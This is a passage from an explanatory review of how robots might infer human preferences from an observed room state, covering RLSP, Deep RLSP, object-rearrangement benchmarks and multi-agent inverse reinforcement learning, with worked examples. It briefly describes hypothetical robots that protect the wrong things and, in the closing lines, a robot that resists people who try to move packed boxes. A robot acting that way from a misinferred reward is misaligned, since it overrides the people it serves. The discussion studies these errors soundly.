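The program had fitted the model only to the times. When the item was present, its predicted times were off by about 1%, but it predicted 41% too many eye movements. A model of Alice could likewise account for the state of her room and still be wrong about what she did there.

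### The price of a richer model

More realistic planners have more parameters, and a single room provides little evidence for setting them. If Alice weighs only the next state and θ is −1, the vase stays intact with probability 0.391. If she plans ahead, θ = −0.67 gives the same probability. The robot can't tell from the vase whether she is short-sighted or plans ahead and cares about it less. It can consider both planners, as Evans and colleagues consider different combinations of preferences and biases. If it thinks the two planners are equally likely, seeing the vase intact raises its belief that Alice wants it whole to 0.77. Assuming only one planner or the other would give 0.73 or 0.80.

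The studies of richer models therefore rely on information that a robot with one snapshot doesn't have. Laidlaw and Dragan supplied the reward function, and *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* assumes several people with the same goal. Evans and colleagues observed complete journeys, but three journeys still left the possible explanations about equally likely. A program might learn people's biases from data instead of having a designer choose them, but it would then need a way to tell a bias from a preference.

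Richer models also take more computation. For each adjustment of θ, RLSP works once backwards and once forwards through the possible states. Modelling a planner with false beliefs requires more states, because what Alice does depends on what she thinks is in the room as well as on what is there. If she may or may not know about each of 20 objects, there are about a million possible states of knowledge for every physical state of the room. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's approximations avoid listing the states, but require solving a new planning problem for every θ tried. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski recommend their methods for uses such as scientific modelling, where a slow answer is acceptable, but a robot about to cross a room with a vase in it has less time.

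## Does simulating the past add anything?

RLSP uses most of its computation to work out what Alice might have done. A robot could skip this and treat the room as an example of what she likes. Lindner and colleagues tested whether that shortcut loses anything. They compared Deep RLSP, their version of the algorithm for environments with too many states to list, to a method that just rewards a robot for resembling the state it found.

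### Running time backwards

Deep RLSP estimates each gradient from 200 simulated pasts instead of summing over every possible past. Few forward simulations would end in the observed state, s₀, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards. An inverse policy, π⁻¹(aₜ | sₜ₊₁), gives the probability of each action Alice could have taken, given the state that followed. A model of the inverse dynamics, P⁻¹(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁), gives the probability of each state she could have been in before, given that action and the state that followed. The algorithm can simulate a past of any length by alternating between the two.

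It then goes to the beginning of each past and simulates forwards from there, using a policy trained on the current θ. The gradient is the difference between the two sets of feature counts:

gradient ≈ average Σ f(s) over backward simulations − average Σ f(s) over forward simulations

Only the backward simulations have to pass through the observed state, so the two averages differ until θ explains what the robot found.

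In the three-choice vase example, this gives the same answer as listing every past. Suppose the current θ is 0 and the robot finds the vase broken. The chance that the vase was still intact before Alice's third choice is 1/7. If it was already broken by then, the chance that it was intact before her second choice is 1/3, and it was certainly intact before her first. Pasts sampled with these probabilities contain 2.43 broken steps on average, and the forward simulations contain 2.125. The difference is 0.30, as before.

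Deep RLSP has to learn most of its components from data. Its features come from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode each state as 30 numbers and reconstruct the state from them. Another network learns the inverse dynamics from 1,000 runs of random actions. The forward policy comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that rewards randomness as well as success and so produces roughly Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The inverse policy learns to predict, from the resulting state, which action the forward policy took. Both policies depend on θ, so the program has to keep retraining them as θ changes.

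Errors in the inverse models build up with each step into the past. Deep RLSP therefore starts with a horizon of one step. It adds a step whenever the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates at the latest, until the horizon reaches ten steps. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual growth crucial. Horizons of up to 30 steps gave worse results.

The exact length of the horizon matters less in Deep RLSP than in RLSP because Deep RLSP doesn't use information about where Alice started. However, a robot that sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport should infer a different flight if she began the day in Tokyo than if she began it in New York, and Deep RLSP's inverse models can't make that distinction. If they traced the broken vase back to a past in which it had always been broken, the forward simulations would also start with a broken vase, both counts would be the same, and the robot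 would learn nothing.

Deep RLSP also leaves out RLSP's correction for luck, because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero over all trajectories. But it doesn't always average to zero over the trajectories that end in one particular state. Leaving it out could therefore matter for a robot that finds the pieces of a vase Alice dropped by accident, though it hardly matters in a physics simulator where chance plays almost no part.

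### Rewarding resemblance

The shortcut, which Lindner and colleagues call AverageFeatures, uses the features of the observed state as the reward weights:

θ = f(s₀) / ‖f(s₀)‖

Dividing by the length of the vector only sets the scale. When there are several observed states, the method averages their features first. It needs no inverse models and no assumption about how Alice chooses.

Lindner and colleagues first ran Deep RLSP and AverageFeatures in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds with the original hand-chosen features. Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had, while AverageFeatures failed in several rooms. In the vase room, the feature is the number of broken vases. The observed state has none, so AverageFeatures gives the feature zero weight and the robot ignores the vase. If the designer had counted intact vases instead, AverageFeatures would probably have protected the vase.

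The other failures depend less on how the designer defined the features. In the battery room, AverageFeatures rewarded the robot for keeping the last battery, although Alice had already used one to run the train. In the apple room, the robot did put apples in the basket, but AverageFeatures also rewarded it for staying where it was, so it avoided the farthest tree. A static comparison can't separate the parts of a state that Alice worked for from the parts that happened to come with them.

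### Running, balancing and falling over

The larger tests used bodies simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including a pole balanced on a cart, a flat two-legged cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained a source policy with SAC on the true reward and took states from its behaviour. Deep RLSP and AverageFeatures had to infer the task from those states.

A third method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy to behave so much like a demonstration that another network can't tell them apart. It received a full transition for each state: the state, the action and the next state. These are the average scores from a single state or transition, over three runs:

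| Task | Source policy | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

AverageFeatures came close to the source policy at running backward and got more than twice Deep RLSP's score. Its lead at running forward is no larger than the variation between runs. The first hopper score is misleading because GAIL's hopper lasted longer by standing still or falling slowly, while the other two jumped and fell over.

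Running is easy to recognise from one state because a MuJoCo state records speeds as well as positions. The state of a cheetah running backwards includes its high backward speed, so a reward for resembling that state is largely a reward for running backwards. Knowing how the cheetah reached that speed adds little.

A balanced pole has no such large value. Suppose the only features were the pole's lean and how fast it was tilting, and the robot saw a nearly upright pole with values of 0.02 and 0.01. AverageFeatures would turn these into weights of 0.89 and 0.45, so the reward would keep rising as the pole leaned further and fell over. This explanation is likely but untested, and the learned features may not correspond to lean and speed. It also suggests that a different shortcut might have worked, such as a penalty on the distance from s₀, like the deviation penalty in the gridworld tests.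 That would favour an upright pole without simulating any past, but Lindner and colleagues didn't include one here.

Deep RLSP's score of 303 for the pendulum is uncertain. The standard error is 299, which for three runs means that one scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. A variant that favoured pasts beginning near a known starting state scored 6 from one observed state and 667 from ten, while the ordinary version scored 303 and 335. With so few runs, these differences could be luck. Because a pole falls almost at once under random actions, the researchers also had to add recordings of an expert balancing it to the training data.

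The best evidence for simulating the past comes from behaviour that is hard to describe with a reward function. Lindner and colleagues used an automatic skill-discovery program to produce two movements for the cheetah, balancing on its front leg and leaping forward. They judged the results by watching videos, because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive. Only Deep RLSP and GAIL came close to either skill, and the policies from AverageFeatures didn't resemble either one at all.

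From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg and hop slowly forward, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. GAIL's cheetah balanced on its front leg and head and barely moved. With 10 or 50 transitions, GAIL no longer produced anything like balancing. Leaping was harder for Deep RLSP, which produced erratic hops from one state and a fairly close match from 50. A single state of a cheetah in mid-air fits many kinds of jump. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the balancing state is more informative because its low joint speeds show that the cheetah isn't in the middle of a flip.

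These successes came from the policy that Deep RLSP learned. The reward function it learned was less reliable. When the researchers optimised that reward more thoroughly, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The "human" and the "robot" had the same body in the experiments, as AIhub points out, so the robot could copy the policy. A household robot can't move as Alice does, so it would have to rely on the reward.

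The tests also favoured Deep RLSP because its model of the human was nearly right by construction. SAC is a maximum-entropy method, so the source policies in the table were already close to Boltzmann-rational, and Deep RLSP used SAC again to simulate them. No person produced any of the observed states. Deep RLSP could also use the simulator itself for forward dynamics, and when the researchers replaced it with a learned model, the resulting policies didn't work in the real simulator.

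### Unfinished tasks

Resemblance to the current state is also a poor guide to what Alice wants when the robot finds the room while she is partway through something, as it may. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a gridworld character standing next to a green key. People conclude that she wants a blue gem, because she needs the key to reach it. A robot that rewarded resemblance to the current state would reward her for staying by the key.

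Chandra and colleagues sample pasts backwards too, with techniques that computer graphics programs use to trace light from a camera back to a lamp. At each step the program picks a likely previous state and weights the sample to correct for that choice. It stops at random, so pasts can be any length. The program also simulates the rest of the journey to each candidate goal, so unlike RLSP, it doesn't require the observation to come at the end.

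Simulating backwards saves many samples in the ten-choice version of the vase example, where only about one forward simulation in 1,000 leaves the vase intact if Alice is indifferent. If the vase is intact now, it must also have been intact in the previous state. Each backward step therefore contributes a factor of 1/2, and one sample gives the exact probability.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues had used over 300,000 samples per goal for their rooms with cookie crumbs. Chandra and colleagues' method gave comparable results with 10. Chandra's group also had 200 people judge snapshots from three settings, including one in which a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with letter blocks. The method's answers correlated strongly with the participants' judgments.

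The cookie-crumb experiment had already compared reconstruction with a simpler method. Lopez-Brau and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict people's judgments from surface features, such as the distances from the crumbs to each corner and door. Its predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.49, compared with 0.94 for the program that reconstructed paths. The simpler model was a fairly weak comparison, since it used only a handful of features and was trained on 22 rooms at a time, but the path program wasn't trained on people's answers. In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the paths they thought each visitor had taken, and the corners and doors on those paths correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgments. People can evidently reconstruct what happened in a way that agrees with the conclusions people draw.

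### Learning from arranged rooms

Most work on tidying robots ignores the past. A program predicts where a person would put an object based on where other objects are. PARSEC, a benchmark that Ramachandruni and Chernova built from online workers' arrangements, tests this kind of prediction. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one of 15 storage spaces, for a total of 432 arrangements. Each test removes some or all of the objects from one arrangement, and a program has to put them back. The program may use what is still on the shelves, the same person's other five arrangements, or both.

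The best program, which used both the current shelves and the extra arrangements, put 59% of the objects where the person had put them. The program that used only the current shelves placed 37% correctly, and 31% in types of storage space that were missing from its training data. Only the better program uses a language model, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the extra arrangements alone. That model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models might do better.

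An exact match is a strict test when people accept several places for an object. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore had 108 people compare the predictions of four programs with the original person's habits. In spaces with several kinds of surface, such as a fridge, 61% of raters thought the best program's arrangement matched those habits perfectly. In grids of identical shelves, only 38% did, and 27% thought none of the four programs had got it right.

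Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, raised the best PARSEC score slightly, to 61%. They trained a small model on one person's earlier arrangements and consulted a language model only when the small model's two best guesses were nearly tied. The small model alone scored 59%, the same as the earlier program, so a few examples of a person's own arrangements can replace a lot of general knowledge.

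Neither program says why an object belongs where it does. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four reasons:

- Spatial practicality means that an object fits the layout of the room.
- Habitual convenience means that things people use often are easy to reach.
- Semantic coherence means that things people use together are close together.
- Commonsense appropriateness means that an object is where most people would look for it.

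In one study, 63 people arranged objects in a simulated kitchen and living room and rated 12 statements about their choices. Their answers grouped into four factors that broadly matched the four reasons and explained 61% of the variation. The arrangements themselves varied widely. The average overlap between two people was 0.27, which for ten objects means they put about four in the same place.

Fashae and colleagues then turned each reason into a score between 0 and 1 and defined a person's reward as a weighted sum of the four scores. RLSP's reward has the same form, but here the weights come from the questionnaire, not the room. A planning program used these weights to arrange ten objects for each of four participants, and matched the person's own placement for 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the objects. The two higher figures are for kitchens, where more of the choices follow convention. Four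 people are too few to show how well the method works in general.

The scores also depend on information that a single view doesn't contain. Habitual convenience compares how often someone uses an object with how easy it is to reach. A robot that sees a kettle on the counter can't tell whether Alice uses it daily or has never put it away.

An older proposal is to look for preferences inside a trained program instead of in the room. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained an agent to collect apples near a simulated human, who became angry and took apples back if the agent collected too many. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but using the fence carried a penalty, so the agent benefited from knowing when the human was about to get angry. Wichers then used 50 labelled examples to train a classifier to tell from the agent's network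 whether the human was content.

Given one content and one discontented case, the classifier ranked them correctly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier that was given only the image of the environment. When the human's raids did not reduce the agent's reward, the figure fell to 79%. The agent had learned about the human's preferences only because they affected its own reward, and it used what it learned to protect its apples. Someone also had to supply the labels, so the method reduces the need for human feedback but does not eliminate it.

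### Wanted or merely there

None of these scene-based methods can distinguish an arrangement Alice wanted from one that merely came about. The benchmarks mostly avoid the problem because people arranged every object on request. But one of Fashae and colleagues' participants put several objects on the coffee table because they didn't belong in the living room. A program that saw only the result would infer that this person likes them on the coffee table. Ramachandruni and Chernova acknowledge that their own program has a similar weakness, since a coffee mug left in the fridge by chance can mislead it.

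Collin and Ayub tested the effect of such mistakes. In their second benchmark, a language model arranged rooms while playing invented residents, and the researchers moved a few objects in some of the rooms to the wrong surface. With two of ten objects misplaced, accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but the best program was right only about 37% of the time even without the errors. The errors were also isolated, whereas in a real home the same unwanted thing may happen every day.

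Suppose Alice's cushions keep sliding off the sofa. If she wants a cushion on the floor, the robot finds it there 90% of the time, and if she wants it on the sofa, the robot still finds it on the floor half the time. If both preferences are equally likely at the start, finding the cushion on the floor raises the probability that she wants it there from 50% to 64%. A robot that treats every position as a choice might assume that she would leave an unwanted cushion on the floor only 10% of the time, and it would then put that probability at 90%. Seeing the cushion there every evening would make it even more confident.

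Simulating the past corrects this error only if the dynamics model includes cushions sliding off sofas. A language model can make the same correction without simulation if it has learned from text that cushions do this. When a common sight has two common explanations, the language model has less evidence to choose between them. Books on the stairs may be there because Alice keeps them there, or because the phone rang while she was carrying them up. A method like Chandra and colleagues' can compare these explanations if someone has given it both candidate goals, keeping the books on the stairs and taking them upstairs, and a model of how Alice carries things around the house.

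## Are humans the only ones shaping the state?

To work out how the books got onto the stairs, a robot has to consider who or what could have put them there. RLSP assumes that one person's choices, together with known dynamics, account for the observed state (the sole-optimiser assumption). Its formula for the likelihood of that state contains only a starting state, Alice's policy and the dynamics. Designers supply the starting state (or a range of possible ones) and the dynamics, so only the policy depends on θ. Under this assumption, anything in the room that the starting state and dynamics don't explain must come from Alice's preferences or from random errors in her choices.

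The assumption matters because, as Lindner and colleagues put it, the robot has to separate what the user couldn't control from what she "deliberately designed". If something outside the formula shaped the room, the robot may miss a preference Alice has, infer one she doesn't have, or even conclude the opposite of what she wants.

### Air that nobody arranged

Shah and colleagues give oxygen as their own counterexample. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, and it does, but people didn't put it there. The atmosphere meets this preference "in spite of" human action, so RLSP would not infer it. RLSP relies on people having changed the world to suit themselves, but here evolution adapted people to an atmosphere that already contained oxygen. The state matches the preference either way, but the likelihood provides evidence of the preference only when human action produced the match.

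RLSP might even infer that people like carbon dioxide, because they add it to the air when they burn fuel. People burn the fuel for warmth, but a robot with a feature for carbon dioxide and none for warmth would have to explain the burning in some other way. Suppose people have three chances to burn fuel and take all of them. Each burning gives a one-time reward of θ, the weight on extra carbon dioxide. Not burning gives 0, and β is 1. The probability that people burn fuel all three times is 0.39 if they want more carbon dioxide (θ = 1), 0.125 if they are indifferent (θ = 0) and 0.02 if they want less (θ = −1). A robot that started with equal probabilities for these three values of θ would now be 73% sure that people want more carbon dioxide.

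Adding a feature for warmth would only partly correct this. If burning always produces both, the robot can't infer which one people wanted, just as RLSP couldn't infer whether Alice wanted to run the toy train or get rid of batteries.

Shah and colleagues think this failure has limited relevance for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems. They seem right about household robots, because Alice could have spoiled most of the natural conditions she enjoys at home. She didn't make the daylight in her living room, but she has owned a tall wardrobe for years and never stood it in front of the window. RLSP can learn from that just as it learns from the vase. It learns nothing about conditions she had no power to spoil, such as the oxygen in the air outside.

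### Things beyond Alice's reach

Quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies, are an extreme case because nothing Alice does affects them. The observed state therefore gives no evidence of her preferences about them, just as it gives none about carpets that keep no footprints. RLSP would still give quasars a weight near zero, as if she didn't care about them.

The mistake is harmless with quasars because the robot can't affect them either. It becomes dangerous when the robot can reach something that Alice couldn't. If she has never been able to reach the wiring above the ceiling, its good condition isn't evidence that she took care of it, and a robot that can climb up there has inferred no reason to leave it alone. The more a robot can do that people couldn't, the more often this problem will arise.

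The robot will usually be unsure whether Alice could have affected something. In the example with three choices and one vase, an intact vase is 4.35 times as likely if Alice wants it whole (θ = −1) as it is if she is indifferent (θ = 0). Now suppose there was an even chance that the vase stood behind glass, where Alice could not have broken it by accident. As in the case where she may have been in another part of the house, the vase is intact 77% of the time if she wants it whole and 56% if she is indifferent, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.37.

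| Chance that the vase stood behind glass | Evidence that she wants it whole, after three choices | After ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.35 to 1 | 440 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.78 to 1 | 4.82 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.37 to 1 | 1.43 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

If we know that no glass protects the vase, the evidence that Alice cares about it keeps growing as she makes more choices without breaking it. With even a 10% chance of glass, that evidence can never exceed 10 to 1, however long we watch, because the vase would survive at least 10% of the time even if she were indifferent.

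The intact vase is also evidence about the glass. If the robot considers the three usual values of θ equally likely, finding the vase intact raises the probability that there was glass from 50% to 82%. Glass explains the intact vase better than any preference does, because even an Alice who wants the vase whole breaks it 46% of the time.

It also matters who put the glass there. Glass that came with the house weakens the case that Alice cares about the vase. If she bought a glass cabinet and put the vase inside, that is better evidence that she cares than any number of careful steps. A robot that treats the cabinet as part of the starting state will underestimate how much she cares.

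### Dust, ice crystals and anthills

When the dynamics leave out a natural process, such as dust settling, the robot attributes its results to Alice. Suppose she makes three choices, each among ten actions, and that each time step with a dusty vase is worth θ to her. In reality, the vase is dusty after every step unless she uses the one action that cleans it. A mistaken robot assumes that the vase stays clean unless she uses one particular action to dirty it, and that it then stays dirty. If both robots start with equal probabilities, their beliefs after seeing a dusty vase are:

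| Robot's dynamics | She wants it dusty (θ = 1) | She is indifferent (θ = 0) | She wants it clean (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust settles by itself | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Only Alice can make it dusty | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The dust hardly changes the robot's beliefs if its model of the dynamics is correct, but with a wrong model it infers that Alice is about 13 times as likely to want dust as to want a clean vase.

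RLSP's defenders can reply that this is an error in the dynamics model, which a robot can learn without knowing what people want. RLSP handled the toy train correctly because its dynamics included the train's movement. This is a good answer for dust, sliding cushions and other common processes. But it requires the list of natural causes to be complete, at least for the features the robot scores, and a robot has no obvious sign that a cause is missing. A dusty vase wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a woman's preference for dust would explain it well.

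Order is not reliable evidence of human preferences, because people are not its only source. Someone must have built a house of cards, which, in AIhub's words, "certainly didn't build itself". But ice crystals form on their own, and gravity pulls planets into spheres. Even signs of hard work toward a goal don't always point to a person, since ants put a great deal of work into building anthills. A robot that took all order as a sign of human purpose might protect an anthill in the middle of Alice's lawn. Common patterns are also unreliable evidence. Most cliffs have no warning signs, and a robot that preserved whatever it usually saw might stop people from putting them up.

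People face the same problem when they come across a stack of rocks in the woods. Kwon, McBean and colleagues built a computational model of the idea that people notice such scenes because they don't look random. In *Entropy, order and agency*, Schachner and Kim (2018) found in experiments that knowledge of causes can override this impression of order. They showed 60 people an animated staircase whose steps were xylophone bars, then hid it behind a curtain and played a short tune. Participants rated whether a ball had rolled down the stairs or a cartoon character called Fred had been on them, from −2 (definitely the ball) to 2 (definitely Fred).

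On one staircase, a ball rolling down would play an orderly descending scale. On the other, the bars were in a scrambled order, so a rolling ball would play a scrambled tune. The average judgments were:

| Tune | Bars in descending order | Bars in scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Scrambled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

People attributed the same descending scale to Fred on one staircase and to the ball on the other. On the staircase with descending bars, they attributed the orderly tune to the ball and the disorderly one to Fred. Order had no effect of its own. A ball could play neither the ascending scale nor the scrambled notes on that staircase, and people were no more inclined to credit Fred with the ascending scale than with the scrambled notes.

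These people knew how the staircase worked, since Schachner and Kim excluded 24 others who failed questions about which steps played the highest and lowest notes. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they understand the mechanism, and RLSP with correct dynamics would do much the same. Without such knowledge, people tend to see too many agents. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe the human ability to detect agents as overactive, to the point that people credit order in nature to supernatural beings.

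Jara-Ettinger and Schachner also describe a cue that RLSP doesn't use. People make mistakes, so slight flaws are a sign of human work. In one experiment, people picked out block towers with small, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones, and in another they tended to think overly perfect objects came from a factory. A robot could use this cue to tell which features of an object are Alice's doing. For example, a potter or a factory gave the vase its symmetry, Alice chose where it stands, and nobody chose the dust, so only the vase's position is direct evidence of how she likes her room.

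### One visitor or two

Most homes have several occupants, and RLSP attributes everything they do to one of them. To avoid this, a robot first has to notice that more than one person was there. Lopez-Brau and colleagues tested whether people can infer this from physical traces. They showed 40 participants 15 small gridworld rooms, each with two piles of cookie crumbs, and asked whether one visitor or two had left the crumbs.

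They compared the answers with a program that reconstructs what happened. For one visitor, the program adds up the probabilities of all the efficient paths that cross both piles. For two, it adds up pairs of paths in which each visitor accounts for one pile:

p(scene | two visitors) = Σ p(scene | t₁, t₂) p(t₁) p(t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two paths. If one efficient path runs through both piles, a single visitor is a good explanation. If the piles are in opposite corners, a single visitor would have had to take a strange detour, so two visitors become more likely.

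The program's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.76, compared with 0.94 in the experiment with a single pile. The 0.76 estimate is imprecise because there were only 15 rooms (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). A simpler model based on surface features reached 0.19. People and the program disagreed most about rooms where one answer was only somewhat more likely. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to compare the number of ways one visitor could have left the crumbs with the number of ways two could.

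The researchers told participants that somebody had been in the room, and their program started by assuming that one visitor and two visitors were equally likely. A robot in a real house would have to work out for itself whether anyone had been there and how likely each number of visitors was. It might use other evidence, such as the number of toothbrushes in the bathroom.

People can also combine traces with what they know about a visitor's past. In another experiment, 160 participants saw one pile of crumbs along with marks showing which door or corner the visitor had chosen on nine earlier visits. Their judgments of the tenth visit correlated at 0.91 with those of the program, which used the same history. A robot that knew each occupant's habits would have a better chance of telling whose crumbs it had found.

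An observer's physical knowledge limits all such reconstruction. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger studied how children use physical reasoning to infer past actions. Lopez-Brau and colleagues illustrate this limit with two upside-down cups. Someone who lifts a cup filled with rice and puts it back will probably leave a few grains on the table, but they could lift a cup holding a few large rocks without leaving a trace. A clean table therefore suggests that nobody lifted the cup of rice, but it is no evidence about the cup of rocks.

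### Who gets the credit

Suppose the robot knows that both Alice and Bob live in the house. Each of them has a reward function and a policy, and the likelihood becomes

p(s₀ | θᴬ, θᴮ) = Σ p(starting state) × Π πᴬ(a | s) πᴮ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

At each step Alice takes action a and Bob takes action b, and the dynamics depend on both. The sum runs over all joint histories that end in the observed state. The robot now has to infer two sets of weights from one observation.

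In a small version of the vase example, Alice walks past the vase once and Bob then does the same. Each is careful or careless, β is 1, and each considers only the state that immediately follows their own choice. If xᴬ and xᴮ are the exponentials of their weights on a broken vase, then

p(intact | θᴬ, θᴮ) = 1 / ((1 + xᴬ)(1 + xᴮ))

Exchanging Alice and Bob leaves this unchanged, so the vase can't favour one over the other. Suppose each of them either wants the vase whole (θ = −1) or is indifferent, and the four combinations are equally likely beforehand:

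| Who wants the vase whole | Belief if the robot finds it intact | Belief if the robot finds it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Only Alice | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Only Bob | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.30 |

An intact vase raises the probability that Alice wants it whole from 0.50 to 0.59. If the robot had wrongly assumed that Alice made both trips, it would have put the probability at 0.68, because it would have credited her with Bob's care as well as her own. A broken vase lowers the probability to 0.44 for each of them, although only one may have been careless.

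Seeing more rooms of the same kind wouldn't tell the robot what Alice and Bob each prefer. Suppose it sees hundreds of vases that both have passed, and 36.6% are intact. That fits either person having θ = −1 while the other is indifferent, or both having θ = −0.42. A curve of other pairs fits equally well, because the robot has measured one number and needs to infer two. To tell Alice's preferences from Bob's, it needs evidence about one of them alone, such as a study that only Alice uses or a week when Bob is away.

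People who share a home also take each other into account. If Alice looks ahead, how careful she is depends on what she expects Bob to do. Suppose she gives a broken vase a weight of −1 and counts it both after her own trip and after his. She is careful 85% of the time if she thinks Bob also wants the vase whole, but 78% of the time if she thinks he wants it broken, because he may well break it anyway. To infer her weight, the robot needs to know what she believes about him.

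Their aims can also conflict. If Alice likes the living room at 24 degrees, Bob likes it at 18, and they keep adjusting the thermostat, the robot may find it at 21. RLSP would infer one person who likes 21 degrees, although neither Alice nor Bob does. The robot would then try to keep the room at a temperature they both want to change.

Some arrangements make sense only if the model includes more than one person. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that people leave small objects on seats to show that the seats are taken. Someone who leaves a jacket on a chair wants other people to keep off the chair, and doesn't particularly want the jacket there. RLSP's model has no one else to receive that message, so RLSP can only infer that the person likes jackets on chairs.

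### What game theory adds

Multi-agent IRL deals with several people whose choices affect one another. Researchers usually assume that the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, in which no one could do better by changing only their own behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that even a complete record of such behaviour can fit many different rewards. Its example is a game called the stag hunt, in which an observer sees two hunters both choose to hunt a stag, which they can catch only together, instead of a hare.

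This shows only that each hunter likes hunting the stag at least as much as switching to a hare while the other continues. The rewards for every other outcome could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of rewards that both fit:

| What the hunters do | First hunter's and second hunter's rewards, version 1 | Rewards, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Only the first hunts the stag | 0 and 0 | −1 and 2 |
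| Only the second hunts the stag | 0 and 0 | 2 and −1 |
| Both hunt hares | −1 and −1 | −10 and −10 |

In version 1, each hunter does best to hunt the stag whatever the other does. In version 2, either could switch to hares without losing any points, but this would lower the other's score by 3 points. The deserted hunter would still hunt the stag, because that scores −1 rather than −10.

If Alice and Bob both clean the kitchen, each may like cleaning, or each may be ready to stop and leave the work to the other. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, but the robot needs to know which is true before it takes over part of the job.

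A single person's behaviour also fits many reward functions. But all of one person's optimal policies earn the same total reward, whereas different equilibria of a game can give the players different total rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose giving each player a bonus for random choices, like the one in the soft Bellman equations. The game then has only one equilibrium, so noisy choice helps make the problem well defined for groups by removing the question of which equilibrium the players settled on.

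The amount of data is another difficulty, because a robot with one snapshot has none of the samples that Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis relies on. In the bound they prove for the version without the bonus, the number of samples grows with the product of the numbers of actions available to each person. With five actions each, that product is 5 for one person, 25 for two and 625 for four.

Recent methods mostly try to infer less than each person's true reward function. *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for one representative set of rewards that fits complete recordings of a group, without treating it as the only correct set. *DIML* (2026) infers the shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, rather than their private rewards. In a household, that mechanism might be a rule that whoever cooks doesn't wash up. A robot that knew the rule would find it easier to fit in, but it still wouldn't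 know who dislikes washing up.

Once the robot starts work, it also changes the state. If it dusts the vase every day and later repeats the inference as though Alice were alone, it will treat its own work as evidence that she dusts. The robot can avoid this mistake because it has a record of what it did. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) describes a setting of this kind, in which a learner and an expert act in the same environment. The learner has its own reward function and infers the expert's from a record of what both did. Correcting for another company's robot would be harder if it had left no record of its cleaning.

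People often use social evidence to work out who did what. *Who went fishing?* starts from the state of a shared kitchen, then studies groups that failed to coordinate. Participants learned how much blame each group member received and used it to infer what each had done and was able to do. A robot that heard Alice scold Bob about the dishes would learn something it could not infer from the dishes alone.

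### What several people have in common

A crowd can also leave clearer evidence than one person. *Wayfinding as a Social Activity* describes "desire lines", the paths that walkers wear into grass by taking the same shortcut. Hundreds of people with different destinations made each path, and it shows that they all prefer the shorter route. But probably none of them wanted a strip of bare earth. A robot with a feature for bare earth and none for walking distance would conclude that they did, and might keep the strip clear of new shoots.

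Shared preferences are also the basis of Shah and colleagues' untested idea of separating standing conditions from tasks. Each person's weights would be the sum of two parts:

θᴬ = θ(shared) + θ(Alice's task)

θᴮ = θ(shared) + θ(Bob's task)

If five people in five separate homes have different tasks and each leaves a vase intact after three choices, the combined evidence for a shared wish to keep vases whole is 4.35 to the fifth power, or about 1,560 to 1. Because their tasks differ, no single task can explain all five intact vases. This approach is also a promising answer to the thermostat problem, because favourite temperatures would belong to the individual parts of people's preferences and the robot would have no shared reason to maintain 21 degrees.

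The calculation depends on an accurate model of how the world changes. If the robot doesn't know that dust settles, each dusty vase is 2.95 times as likely under a wish for dust as under indifference. Five dusty vases then favour a shared love of dust by about 220 to 1. Natural processes and convenient side effects are the same in every home, so they look just like shared norms, and seeing more homes makes the robot more confident in its mistake.

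The method would also require knowing who left which traces, or at least that the people had different tasks. In the house Alice and Bob share, the robot sees only the combined result of their actions.

### Moving boxes and messy rooms

Even when Alice lives alone and the robot's model of the dynamics is complete, the state the robot observes may be only a step towards what she wants. Suppose the robot arrives the day before she moves out and finds the living room full of boxes. RLSP assumes that her plans end when the robot arrives, so it can explain the packing only by what she gained before then or by the room as it is now. The robot will infer that she likes having boxes in her living room, and it might leave them there, still packed, and resist anyone who tries to unpack them or carry them to the van.

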